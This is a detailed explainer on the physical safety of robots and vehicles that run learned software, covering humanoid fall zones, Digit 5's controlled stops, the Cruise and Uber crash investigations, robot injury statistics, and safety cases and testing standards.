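Cutting the power is usually safe for the warehouse's arm, because the brakes then hold it still. But if the gripper holds a 20-kilogram box by suction, cutting the power to the vacuum pump may drop the box on somebody's foot. A gripper held shut by springs, or a valve that traps the vacuum, prevents this without software.

No spring or valve can make a driverless car safe if the power is cut at 100 kilometres per hour. Something still has to steer and brake when the computer shuts down. If the car then stops in a fast lane, another driver may run into it.

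Cutting the power to a two-legged humanoid can make it fall even when it is standing still, because it is dynamically stable and has to keep moving its motors to stay upright. According to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026), Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, has 30 electric motors, and its drive-level control runs about 1,000 times a second. Brakes on the joints would keep such a robot up only if its weight happened to be over its feet, so it would topple if stopped in the middle of a step.

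A safe stop therefore depends on the software that steers the car or balances the humanoid, which makes that software part of the safety function. A designer cannot leave it untrusted and rely on a separate controller to cut the power. This is especially awkward for walking robots, because their balance software is usually a learned policy.

### How far a humanoid falls

techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* gives Digit 5's height as 1.81 metres, its reach as 2.2 metres and its weight as 129 kilograms. If the robot topples like a stiff pole hinged at the feet, its head lands 1.81 metres away. With its arms stretched overhead, its hands land 2.2 metres away.

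A uniform pole of that height takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor from a lean of 5 degrees. Somebody who walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second without noticing the fall covers another 2.1 metres in that time. To stay clear, she has to be at least this far away when the fall begins:

$$2.2 + 1.6 \times 1.3 \approx 4.3 \text{ m}$$

If a robot toppled like a rigid pole, its top would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, nearly 30 times the "reduced speed" at which an industrial arm may move while a technician works beside it. A robot without power would probably fold at the knees and land closer to where it stood than a pole would. If it stumbled forward before falling, it could land further away, and so could any box it was carrying.

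Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot maker iRobot, chose a similar distance based on experience. Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that an earlier Digit once fell close to him and that he has been reluctant to go near walking robots since. Ten feet (about 3 metres) is enough if he stands still but not if he is walking towards the robot.

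### From a remote button to a controlled stop

When Agility Robotics moved from a remote stop button to an external safety controller, a lost connection could make its robot Digit fall. Designers can safely have a robot arm cut its power whenever it loses the signal, but if Digit did the same, even a brief connection fault could endanger people.

Agility Robotics gave its humanoid robot Digit an onboard safety PLC, a control pendant for staff at the site, and a category 1 stop, which Digit can make by itself when it loses its connection. After somebody presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

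A March 2025 press release from Agility Robotics rates the safety PLC's functions at performance level d (PL d), but gives no rating for the software that balances Digit during the stop. The safety PLC can trigger a controlled stop in response to a bug in that software, but if the faulty software has to carry out the stop, the robot may fall anyway. A timer that cuts the power after a few seconds is a good backup on an arm, but in this case it would make the fall certain.

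In July 2025, Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations with New ISO Safety* (2025) still described Digit as confined to defined work zones. The barriers are also a commercial problem. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes Agility's chief business officer saying that a warehouse can't put 150 robots behind 10-by-20 plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres.

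### Digit 5 sits down

Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work without barriers, on 15 September 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the robot moves aside or stands still when it detects a person at a distance, and can squat into a seated position when the person comes very close. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* adds that it can slow down first and may switch off its motors at close range. According to techAU, a separate safety controller triggers these responses.

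Sitting is a sensible safe state because a seated robot has much less height to fall from and may not need its motors to stay put. But sitting down takes time. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. If the robot needed 0.3 seconds to react and 1 second to sit (both assumed figures), a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover about 2.1 metres before it was down. If the person first came into view 1.5 metres away, they would reach the robot while it was still moving.

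Sensors outside the robot could detect her earlier. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with FORT Robotics, a safety company, on a stop pendant and on systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors. Digit would then rely again on an external connection that can fail, so it needs a safe response to losing that connection, such as slowing down near blind corners.

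In November 2026, Digit 5 was neither certified nor in general use. Agility's chief technology officer said in September that the company was still building its safety case, the structured argument that the robot is safe enough for its intended use. According to techAU, the company expects to receive the CE mark, which a machine needs for the European market. La Nación's *Así es el Robot humanoide Digit 5 de Nvidia que busca revolucionar*, which covers an announcement on 22 October, lists NVIDIA's inspection and the outside certification as future steps. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027, with general availability by the end of that year. On 11 November, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) still described Digit 5 as under development.

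Agility says its robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. Earlier models worked those hours behind barriers, so the record is evidence that Digit can do useful work, but it is almost no evidence of how safely Digit 5 will work around people.

### Wheels, weight and distance

A wide wheeled base avoids most of the danger of cutting the power, because the robot stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the area between its wheels. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable than wheeled ones and a bigger risk near people.

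A wheeled robot can still tip over if it brakes too hard. Take a base whose wheels are 0.3 metres in front of the centre of mass, which is 0.9 metres above the floor. The robot starts to tip when its deceleration exceeds:

$$a = 9.81 \times \frac{0.3}{0.9} \approx 3.3 \text{ m/s}^2$$

If it lifts a box high enough to raise the combined centre of mass to 1.2 metres, the limit falls to about 2.5. A designer can calculate this limit in advance and set the brakes to match. Wheels can't climb stairs or step over a hose, but many warehouses have flat floors, and a buyer for one of those should ask whether the robot needs legs.

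A lighter robot of the same height does less harm when it falls, but it reaches just as far. Digit 5, treated as a falling pole, hits the floor with about 1,150 joules of energy. A robot as tall but half the weight would hit with half the energy and still reach 2.2 metres. It would probably also lift less than the 22.7 kilograms that Digit 5 can.

Keeping people out of the fall zone does not rely on the balance software, but it takes a lot of space. A circle with a radius of 4.3 metres covers 58 square metres, about three times the area of a 10-by-20-foot enclosure. The enclosure can be smaller because its walls keep people out, but the walls must withstand a falling robot.

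Controlled kneeling saves that space, so it appeals to companies that want to remove the fences. But it is the only one of these measures that depends on software working in an emergency. A self-driving car's fallback manoeuvre has the same weakness, and one badly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After the crash, it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and it hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two investigations into one timeline.

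At about 9.29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a red signal. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. She left that lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

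| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
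| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. She survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The car moved off again because its software had classified the collision as a side impact. This led to a pullover instead of an emergency stop, as IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* explains. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent also found that the software failed to detect where the woman was and was wrong about the position of the car, which was already in the lane next to the kerb.

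A pullover is meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It is often the right choice, for instance after a sensor fault on a busy road. Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because stranded ones had drawn heavy criticism. But in this case the car was already in the safest state available to it, and the software took it out of that state after a twentieth of a second.

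Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise did. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them.

Exponent found no hardware or software that failed to work as built. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise's report stresses that the crash wouldn't have happened without the Nissan. Koopman replies that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Whoever is right about the first impact, the Nissan can't explain why the Cruise car started moving again after it had stopped.

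Cruise commissioned both investigations. The law firm interviewed no regulators and did not review safety engineering, and parts of Exponent's published analysis are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the most favourable light. The law firm still found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day, but that in its first meetings with state and federal regulators, Cruise played or tried to play a video without mentioning the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership and misjudgement and found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles.

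### Building a fallback that can be trusted

The pullover relied on the same perception software that had just lost track of the woman, and which never established that she was under the car. A much simpler measurement ended the pullover. Her body was holding the car back, so the left front wheel spun, and the mismatch triggered the degraded mode.

A fallback therefore needs its own sensors, preferably ones that measure something simple. On a humanoid, these could be a tilt sensor, joint sensors and force sensors in the feet, all wired separately from the cameras and main computer. The fallback also needs its own power supply, with enough energy to get the robot to the floor if the main battery fails.

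The backup logic must also be separate from the main software, and small enough to test thoroughly. Auto GCAS, the aircraft system that rolls and pulls up to avoid the ground, uses a fixed manoeuvre. But a fixed kneeling routine can't work from every posture. If the robot is in mid-stride with a heavy box overhead, the backup may already be unable to prevent a fall. As in the Simplex architecture, the monitor would have to restrict the main software to states from which the backup can still make the robot kneel.

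Finally, no single safe state suits every emergency. For a robot like Digit, the choices might be:

| Situation | Safest response | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A person is several metres away | Stand still or step aside | Walking towards her |
| A person is close and the floor is clear | Sit down | Staying upright, with the risk of a fall |
| A person is lying at the robot's feet | Hold still and call for help | Sitting on her |
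| The main computer fails | Kneel under backup control | Cutting the power first |
| A fall is unavoidable | Fold the arms and legs | Falling at full stretch |

A person lying at the robot's feet is in the same danger as the woman under the Cruise car. If the software detects only that somebody is very close, it may make the robot sit, lowering 129 kilograms onto that person. After any contact, the robot should by default stay still until a separate sensor or a person confirms that the space is clear. Koopman likewise argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote assistance and shouldn't move until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, is certain.

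Engineers have to test the robot's choice of manoeuvre as well as each manoeuvre, by triggering faults at different points in the stride, with different loads and with dummies in different positions. Suppose the robot needs its fallback once every 1,000 hours. To keep dangerous failures below one in a million hours, the limit for PL d, the fallback must fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. At five minutes each, the trials would take 250 hours, and engineers would have to repeat them after a significant change to the balance software.

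## What do accidents show about software and authority?

Few robot accidents are investigated as thoroughly as the Cruise crash was. Most get only a line or two in a government or insurance database. An entry usually describes the injury and often the task, but it rarely records which software was moving the robot or who had told it to move.

### Forty-one deaths

The most careful US count of robot-related deaths comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", read every match and confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 cases, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the census entry specifies the maintenance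 task, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

People doing these jobs have to go where the robot works, often because it has just stopped. Layne summarises several investigated deaths in which the machine started moving again. One worker had climbed onto a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine ran its next cycle. A robotic platform struck a second worker after a light sensor was accidentally tripped. Another worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated.

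Nothing in these summaries points to a software fault. In each case the machine still had power and nobody had locked it out. In lockout, the standard precaution, a technician switches off the energy supply and puts her own padlock on the switch. This is one of the strictest permission rules a factory has, because no program, colleague or remote operator can start the machine until she removes the padlock.

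Layne doesn't count how many people went past a guard or how many robots started unexpectedly. Ten of the entries mention a cell, cage or curtain, but a mention doesn't show that anyone went past one.

The totals are uncertain too. Layne believes the keyword search missed some deaths and treats the maintenance figure as a minimum. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more in a shorter period. Since there is no agreed definition of a robot, different search rules could explain much of the gap. Searches also return deaths that robots didn't cause. One of the newest results for "robot" in *Accident Search Results*, a database run by the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, is the case of an employee who died of natural causes.

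### A thousand injuries in Ohio

Injuries are more common than deaths, so they give researchers more data. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 insurance claims. About 85% involved at most a week off work. One man reached under a driverless vehicle for its safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

Many of the claims had little to do with how a robot moves. The robot had no power in 202 of them. Lifting, pushing and other strain accounted for 222 claims. Falls, slips and trips accounted for 114, which was 10.6% of the claims but 29.5% of the cost. Some claims may belong to both the unpowered group and one of the other two.

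The records are too incomplete to show how well cages work. The robot was in a cage in 150 claims and had no cage in 336, but in the other 590 it was unclear. Even with a complete count, we would also need to know how many robots in Ohio had cages and how many didn't.

Suresh and colleagues also classed 75.7% of the claims as "collaborative". Their category covers tasks such as welding, assembly and material handling, and it goes back to 2001, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the injuries came from robot arms sold for use without a fence.

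Claims from manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but without reliable employee numbers they couldn't calculate injury rates. Each person's risk would have stayed about the same if the number of people working near robots had also fallen by two-thirds, and would have fallen by about five-sixths if that number had doubled. The pandemic may also have affected the figure for 2020, the last year in the data.

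*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers only severe accidents, 77 of them in the US from 2015 to 2022. It recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or finger, and ways to prevent finger amputations after contact. A scanner designed to detect whole people on the floor may miss a hand that reaches in from the side.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* provides better evidence on unexpected starts. It covers 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. In over half, parts of the robot trapped the worker, according to MSC Direct, an industrial supplier. Another third were collisions, most of which the study linked to "irresponsible approaches" by workers or to the robot suddenly starting up. Calling an approach "irresponsible" blames the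 worker, but the same approach might have done no harm if an open gate had stopped the robot and kept it stopped.

None of these studies sorts accidents by control software. Layne recorded the type of robot, whether it was moving under its own power and whether anyone was maintaining it, and Suresh and colleagues recorded mobility, cages and power. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that injury databases lack standard codes for robots and details of how each accident happened. To learn what the software contributed, investigators have to reconstruct an accident second by second, as they did after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

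### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes that crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber had converted to test its own driving software. At 9.58 p.m. it hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to NTSB, the road was dry and the street lights were on. An operator sat in the driver's seat, and Uber relied on her to take over if the software made a mistake.

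The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the investigation quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. At about 64 kilometres per hour, the car was then roughly 100 metres away. The software changed its classification of her several times (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019), but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

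These changes were dangerous because, as *Blind Spot* explains, the software reset its tracking after each one and so didn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. Software needs at least two positions to calculate how fast somebody is walking and in which direction.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. Moments later it detected a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. The car needed to make an emergency stop, but Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because those functions behaved erratically. With 0.2 seconds left, the car alerted the operator that it had begun to slow down gradually, and she grabbed the wheel.

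We can roughly estimate how much the timing mattered by assuming that the car travels at a steady 64 kilometres per hour until it brakes and can then slow at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable rate on a dry road.

| Hard braking starts | Distance to Herzberg | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds before impact | 71 m | The car stops after 23 m |
| 1.2 seconds before impact | 21 m | It hits her at about 16 km/h |
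| 0.2 seconds before impact | 3.6 m | It hits her at about 59 km/h |

Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual speeds would be somewhat higher than those in the last two rows. Still, full braking soon after the software recognised the collision course would have made the impact much weaker, despite the four seconds already lost by the software.

### Two brakes off, one person watching

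The Volvo came from the factory with collision avoidance and automatic emergency braking. Uber modified the car so that these were off whenever the computer was driving and on when a human was. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said this was because its driving system wasn't compatible with Volvo's brake system at the time.

Uber had understandable reasons for both decisions. If two systems can brake independently, they may interfere with each other, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind. But once Uber had turned off both safeguards, the operator was the only protection left against a mistake by the driving software.

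Video from inside the test car shows the operator looking away from the road for an extended period, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The unit running the tests also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

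The crash in Tempe was not the operator's fault alone, because even an attentive operator would have had little help from the car. On the pressure vessel, an alarm gives the operator time to respond, and engineers still assume that one response in ten fails. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The operator could have prevented the crash only by noticing Herzberg without any prompt, after a long stretch in which she had not had to intervene.

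The most important permission was the one to relax a safeguard. Uber's developers could turn off the factory braking, and they designed the system to do so whenever the computer took over, which was when the car most needed an independent brake. The warehouse would do the same if its scanner switched off whenever the learned policy started running.

The missing layer was an automatic brake that didn't depend on how the driving software classified what was ahead. Such a brake could have slowed the car for anything solid in the lane, whether a pedestrian, a bicycle or a fallen box. It would sometimes have braked for a plastic bag, but needless braking is less of a problem in a test car than in a taxi full of passengers.

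Uber later rewrote the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's claim, and its engineers had already studied the crash in detail. Better perception would probably have saved her, but working automatic braking might also have saved her, even with the perception software Uber already had.

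### Humanoids in a crowd

In early June 2026, a video spread of a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in China, with adults and children standing around it. The robot threw a few punches, turned in a circle and kicked a boy. According to East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026), the boy doubled over and sat down. Chinese state media reported that the park paused the performance and that he was not seriously hurt.

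Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, places the park in Xinjiang and cites local reports that the robot was a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. Robots in shows like this usually perform preprogrammed movements, so the kick was probably scripted. Neither report specifies who started the routine or whether anyone nearby held a remote control or a stop button.

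The boy had leaned in close, and the next move in the robot's routine was a spinning kick. Nothing in the reports suggests that its software had registered him, though some people online compared the robot to the Terminator. The Indian Express' *‘One software update away from Terminator’* (2026) notes that the robot steadied itself almost instantly after the impact. Good balance software keeps the robot from falling on people, but it doesn't check whether there is space for a kick.

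Lim gives the G1's kicking force as about 100 newtons, which is roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object at rest, though Lim compares it to the impact of one. The force of an impact also depends on how fast the foot is moving and how quickly it stops, so how badly the kick could have hurt him can't be judged from this figure. For comparison, a Class I industrial robot must not be able to push with more than 50 newtons.

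In March 2026, another G1 injured a child with its arm while performing a dance routine at a festival in Shanxi Province, according to Lim. That routine was probably scripted as well. Lim also mentions a robot that left its track at a sports event and ran into a spectator, but doesn't say whether a person or a program was steering it.

A barrier placed further out than the robot could kick or fall would have protected both children without any new software. Factories have used such barriers for decades. Show organisers have a reason to avoid them, since the audience comes to see the robot up close.

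### Sorting the cases

Most of these accidents have more than one cause. The Cruise crash and the explosion at the Bayer plant are included here for comparison.

| Case | What failed | Could different control software have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moulding machine runs with a worker on top of the robot | Procedure | Probably not |
| Light sensor sets off a robotic platform | Guarding | Only with a rule that blocks the start until somebody resets it |
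| Forklift restarts while a worker clears debris | Procedure | Perhaps, if it had detected the worker |
| Uber, Tempe | Perception, permission, procedure | Yes |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Perception, fallback | Yes |
| Bayer, West Virginia | Permission, procedure | Not if operators could still bypass the interlocks |
| Humanoid kicks a boy | Guarding | Only if it had detected people nearby |
| Humanoid's arm hits a child | Guarding | Only if it had detected people nearby |
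| Robot leaves its track | Motion, guarding | Possibly |

Some of the entries are debatable. For example, the light-sensor death could also count as a permission failure, because the sensor was allowed to start the machine while someone was in its path.

Almost no software would have prevented the accidents in which a person was working on a machine that still had power, or standing within reach of one that couldn't detect people. The same is true of strains and falls near a motionless robot. The worker on top of the moulding machine needed a padlock to keep the power off. A better motion planner wouldn't have helped, since the movement that killed them was presumably a normal part of the cycle.

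In the two car crashes, unlike the other cases in the table, the software misjudged the situation. Only these crashes have a detailed public account of what the software calculated, so perception failures may be more common among robots than the table suggests.

A learned policy could still affect maintenance accidents by changing how often people have to enter the robot's work area. Suppose the warehouse robot jams on odd-sized boxes eight times a shift under the old program and twice under the learned policy. If the technician takes the same care each time, her exposure falls by three-quarters. However, when the robot stops halfway through a task, she can look up its next move only if it runs a fixed program. Neither difference matters while her padlock is on the switch, but the death records suggest that people often don't lock it.

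### Injuries without a number of hours

Buyers would most like to compare the number of injuries per million hours for robots with fixed programs and robots with learned policies. They can't, because there is no reliable count of the hours that robots with learned software have worked, and injury records rarely identify the software.

The published figures also end before companies began to put vision-language-action models on robots in any number. Layne's end in 2017 and the Ohio claims in 2020. Most of the deaths Layne found seem to have involved traditional industrial robots. Later US figures won't simply extend the series, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its injury codes for 2023 and describes the revision as a break with earlier years.

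Videos can't fill the gap. People around the world will see a robot kick a child in front of a crowd, but a technician's death in a moulding cell may be recorded only as a line in a database. The June video proves that such a kick can happen, but without knowing how many shows these robots have performed, nobody can tell whether it happens once in a hundred shows or once in a hundred thousand.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports should include the robot's model number. That would help trace mechanical faults but not so much software ones, since the same G1 can run a scripted dance, follow a remote control or carry out a learned policy. To separate these cases, a report would also need to state the software version, the source of the last command, and which safeguards were on at the time.

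## What must be shown before a robot with learned software may work among people?

Nobody can yet calculate an injury rate for robots with learned software from existing records, so a company that wants to put one among people has to use tests, calculations and the design itself to argue that it is safe. Companies usually present this as a structured argument called a safety case, which Agility was still building for Digit 5 in September 2026. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

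A safety case can become a formality. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the writers of its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades.

### A safety case for the box-moving robot

The main claim has to specify a place, a use and a limit on harm. For the warehouse, it could be that the arm seriously injures somebody less than once in a million hours when running its learned policy on this site with boxes of up to 15 kilograms. Five smaller claims support this claim.

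| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before anyone who walks up can reach it | Certificates for the scanner and safety controller; stopping times measured with the heaviest box | The policy picks up two boxes that are stuck together |
| Nobody can reach the moving arm while the scanner is muted | None | The worker comes to collect the pallet |
| A box in the gripper won't fall on anyone | Grip tests, including some with the power off | A type of box that nobody tested |
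| Only authorised people can change the limits | Locked settings, signed updates, access records | A technician lends out her key |
| The arm can't start while a technician is working on it | Padlocks and unannounced inspections | She skips the padlock for a quick job |

Suppose the case for a robot's safety depends on five claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

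The claim about muting is the weakest. At 300 boxes an hour and 100 boxes to a pallet, the safety controller mutes the scanner for 30 seconds an hour. If people step onto the strip of floor 10 times an hour at random moments, somebody does so during muting about once every 12 hours. It probably happens more often, because the worker comes for full pallets. Even if only one such entry in 1,000 led to a serious injury, there would be a serious injury every 12,000 hours, more than 80 times as often as the limit allows.

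The warehouse could fix this by having the safety controller hold the arm still during muting. The worker would then restart it from the spot where she can see the whole cell. This fix wouldn't require proving anything about the learned policy. If each restart takes another ten seconds, the arm loses one minute an hour.

### UL 4600, AMLAS and ISO 21448

Engineers have several guides to what a safety case for learned software should contain. One of them, UL 4600, covers whole autonomous products, mainly driverless cars. The US organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020, and Koopman, who later analysed the Cruise crash, wrote the original draft. Developers have to write a safety case, address long lists of easily overlooked problems, and get an independent assessment. They choose the acceptable level of risk themselves and have to defend their choice.

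UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal a false claim after the product is in use. The warehouse could count how often the scanner stops the arm. If the safety case is based on one stop a month and the log records one a day, something in the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, deals with one learned component at a time. Suppose the warehouse adds a camera model that stops the arm for people during muting. AMLAS takes its developers through six stages:

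1. They describe the model's job within the whole system and the hazards it affects.
2. They turn "stop for people" into requirements they can test, such as how quickly the model must detect someone who is crouching or half hidden.
3. They collect pictures that cover those requirements and keep some aside for the final tests.
4. They train the model and record why they chose that design.
5. They test it against the requirements with pictures that played no part in training.
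6. They install it and check that it still works with the real camera, computer and lighting.

Each stage adds a part to the safety case. If the model later fails to detect someone in a hooded coat, an investigator can find out whether the requirement left out hoods, the training pictures left them out, or the training failed to use the pictures that showed them.

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on dangers that arise without a fault, sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers make the known hazardous situations safer and search for unknown ones with varied tests and data from the road. The Cruise crash shows why dangers without a fault matter, because Exponent found no hardware or software that had failed to work as built. A robot maker can borrow the method, though the standard covers only road vehicles.

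### Three million hours without a failure

None of these guides specifies how much testing is enough. For a model inside a safety function at performance level d (PL d), which may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, statistics gives an answer. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of having none in *T* hours is *e* to the power of −λ*T*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, engineers need a test so long that a robot exactly at the limit would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

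$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{10^{-6}} = 3 \text{ million hours}$$

A fleet of 500 robots that each work 16 hours a day logs 8,000 hours a day, so a 3-million-hour test takes 375 days, or longer if there is any failure.

| Dangerous failures during the test | Hours needed | Days for 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 375 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 593 |
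| 2 | 6.3 million | 787 |

A robot whose true failure rate is one in 3 million hours, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37% chance of finishing the test in 375 days without a failure.

The company also has to notice when the model fails. Most people the model fails to detect will not be hurt, so counting injuries would miss nearly all of its errors. The company can learn more, and more safely, by running the model in the background while a certified scanner still controls the robot's stops, then comparing the two.

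Few companies have nearly this much experience. Even if Agility's robots had spent their 65,000 hours among people without a dangerous failure, that would support only the claim that such failures happen less than once in about 22,000 hours.

### A new model or a new building

The 3 million hours are evidence only about the model that was running at the time. Retraining can change any of a model's behaviour, so strictly speaking the count starts again. If the supplier updates the model every 30 days, each version accumulates 240,000 hours. If there are no failures in that time, the supplier can claim only that the failure rate is below one in 80,000 hours, a bound 12.5 times the limit.

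Developers can keep part of the evidence for a camera model after an update by running the new version on every picture from the old trial and checking whether it detects the same people. They have to keep some recordings unseen, or they may gradually tune the model to pass that particular test. The method works less well for a policy that moves the arm, because once the new version moves differently, the old recording no longer shows what the camera would have seen.

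A new site can weaken the result even if the model stays the same. Suppose that in the original warehouses, somebody wore a hooded winter coat in one hour out of every 1,000. The trial then included only 3,000 such hours, and having no failures in them shows only that the model fails less than once per 1,000 such hours. If the next customer runs a cold store where people wear these coats half the time, the trial shows only that the model would fail less than once in 2,000 hours there. This upper bound is 500 times the limit, even though the trial met the limit for the original warehouses.

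### What simulation and a separate safety layer add

In simulation, developers can skip the hours in which nothing happens. At 10 entries an hour, 3 million hours contain 30 million entries. If each entry takes 10 seconds to simulate, all of them would take about 83,000 hours on one computer, or about three and a half days on 1,000 computers. Developers can also put a hooded coat in every scene, or repeat the whole set after each update.

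Simulated testing can't simply replace real testing, because a simulator may reproduce coats, reflections or camera noise inaccurately. Developers can check the simulator's accuracy by recreating real situations in it and comparing the results with what happened. Even then, simulation is better at finding failures than at showing that none remain, since developers can't simulate situations they haven't thought of.

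A separate safety layer reduces what the model has to prove. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement less than once in 1,000 hours, and the scanner and safety controller fail to stop one such movement in 1,000:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \text{ per hour}$$

Showing that the policy makes fewer than one dangerous movement in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours instead of 3 million. One robot could do that in 188 days, and 500 robots could do it in six hours, though six hours would include too few unusual situations. After an update, the warehouse could repeat the test without waiting a year.

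This calculation depends on the two layers failing independently, and it covers only movements that the safety layer can detect. The scanner does not protect people from a dropped box, for example. A learned safety filter helps less, because its failure rate needs testing too.

### Which standard covers which robot

Robot standards divide machines by where they work and how they stay upright. CEN's edition of ISO 10218-1 excludes consumer products, medical and healthcare robots, and service robots that the public can approach. If the warehouse's robot arm were moved into a shop, the standard would no longer cover it, even with the same hardware and software. When an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, the standard also excludes the hazards created by the platform's movement.

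Service robots in shops, hotels and homes come under ISO 13482. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the standard covers personal and commercial service robots but not industrial or medical ones. The current edition dates from 2014. ISO registered the final draft of its replacement in July 2025, and the draft was still awaiting approval in June 2026.

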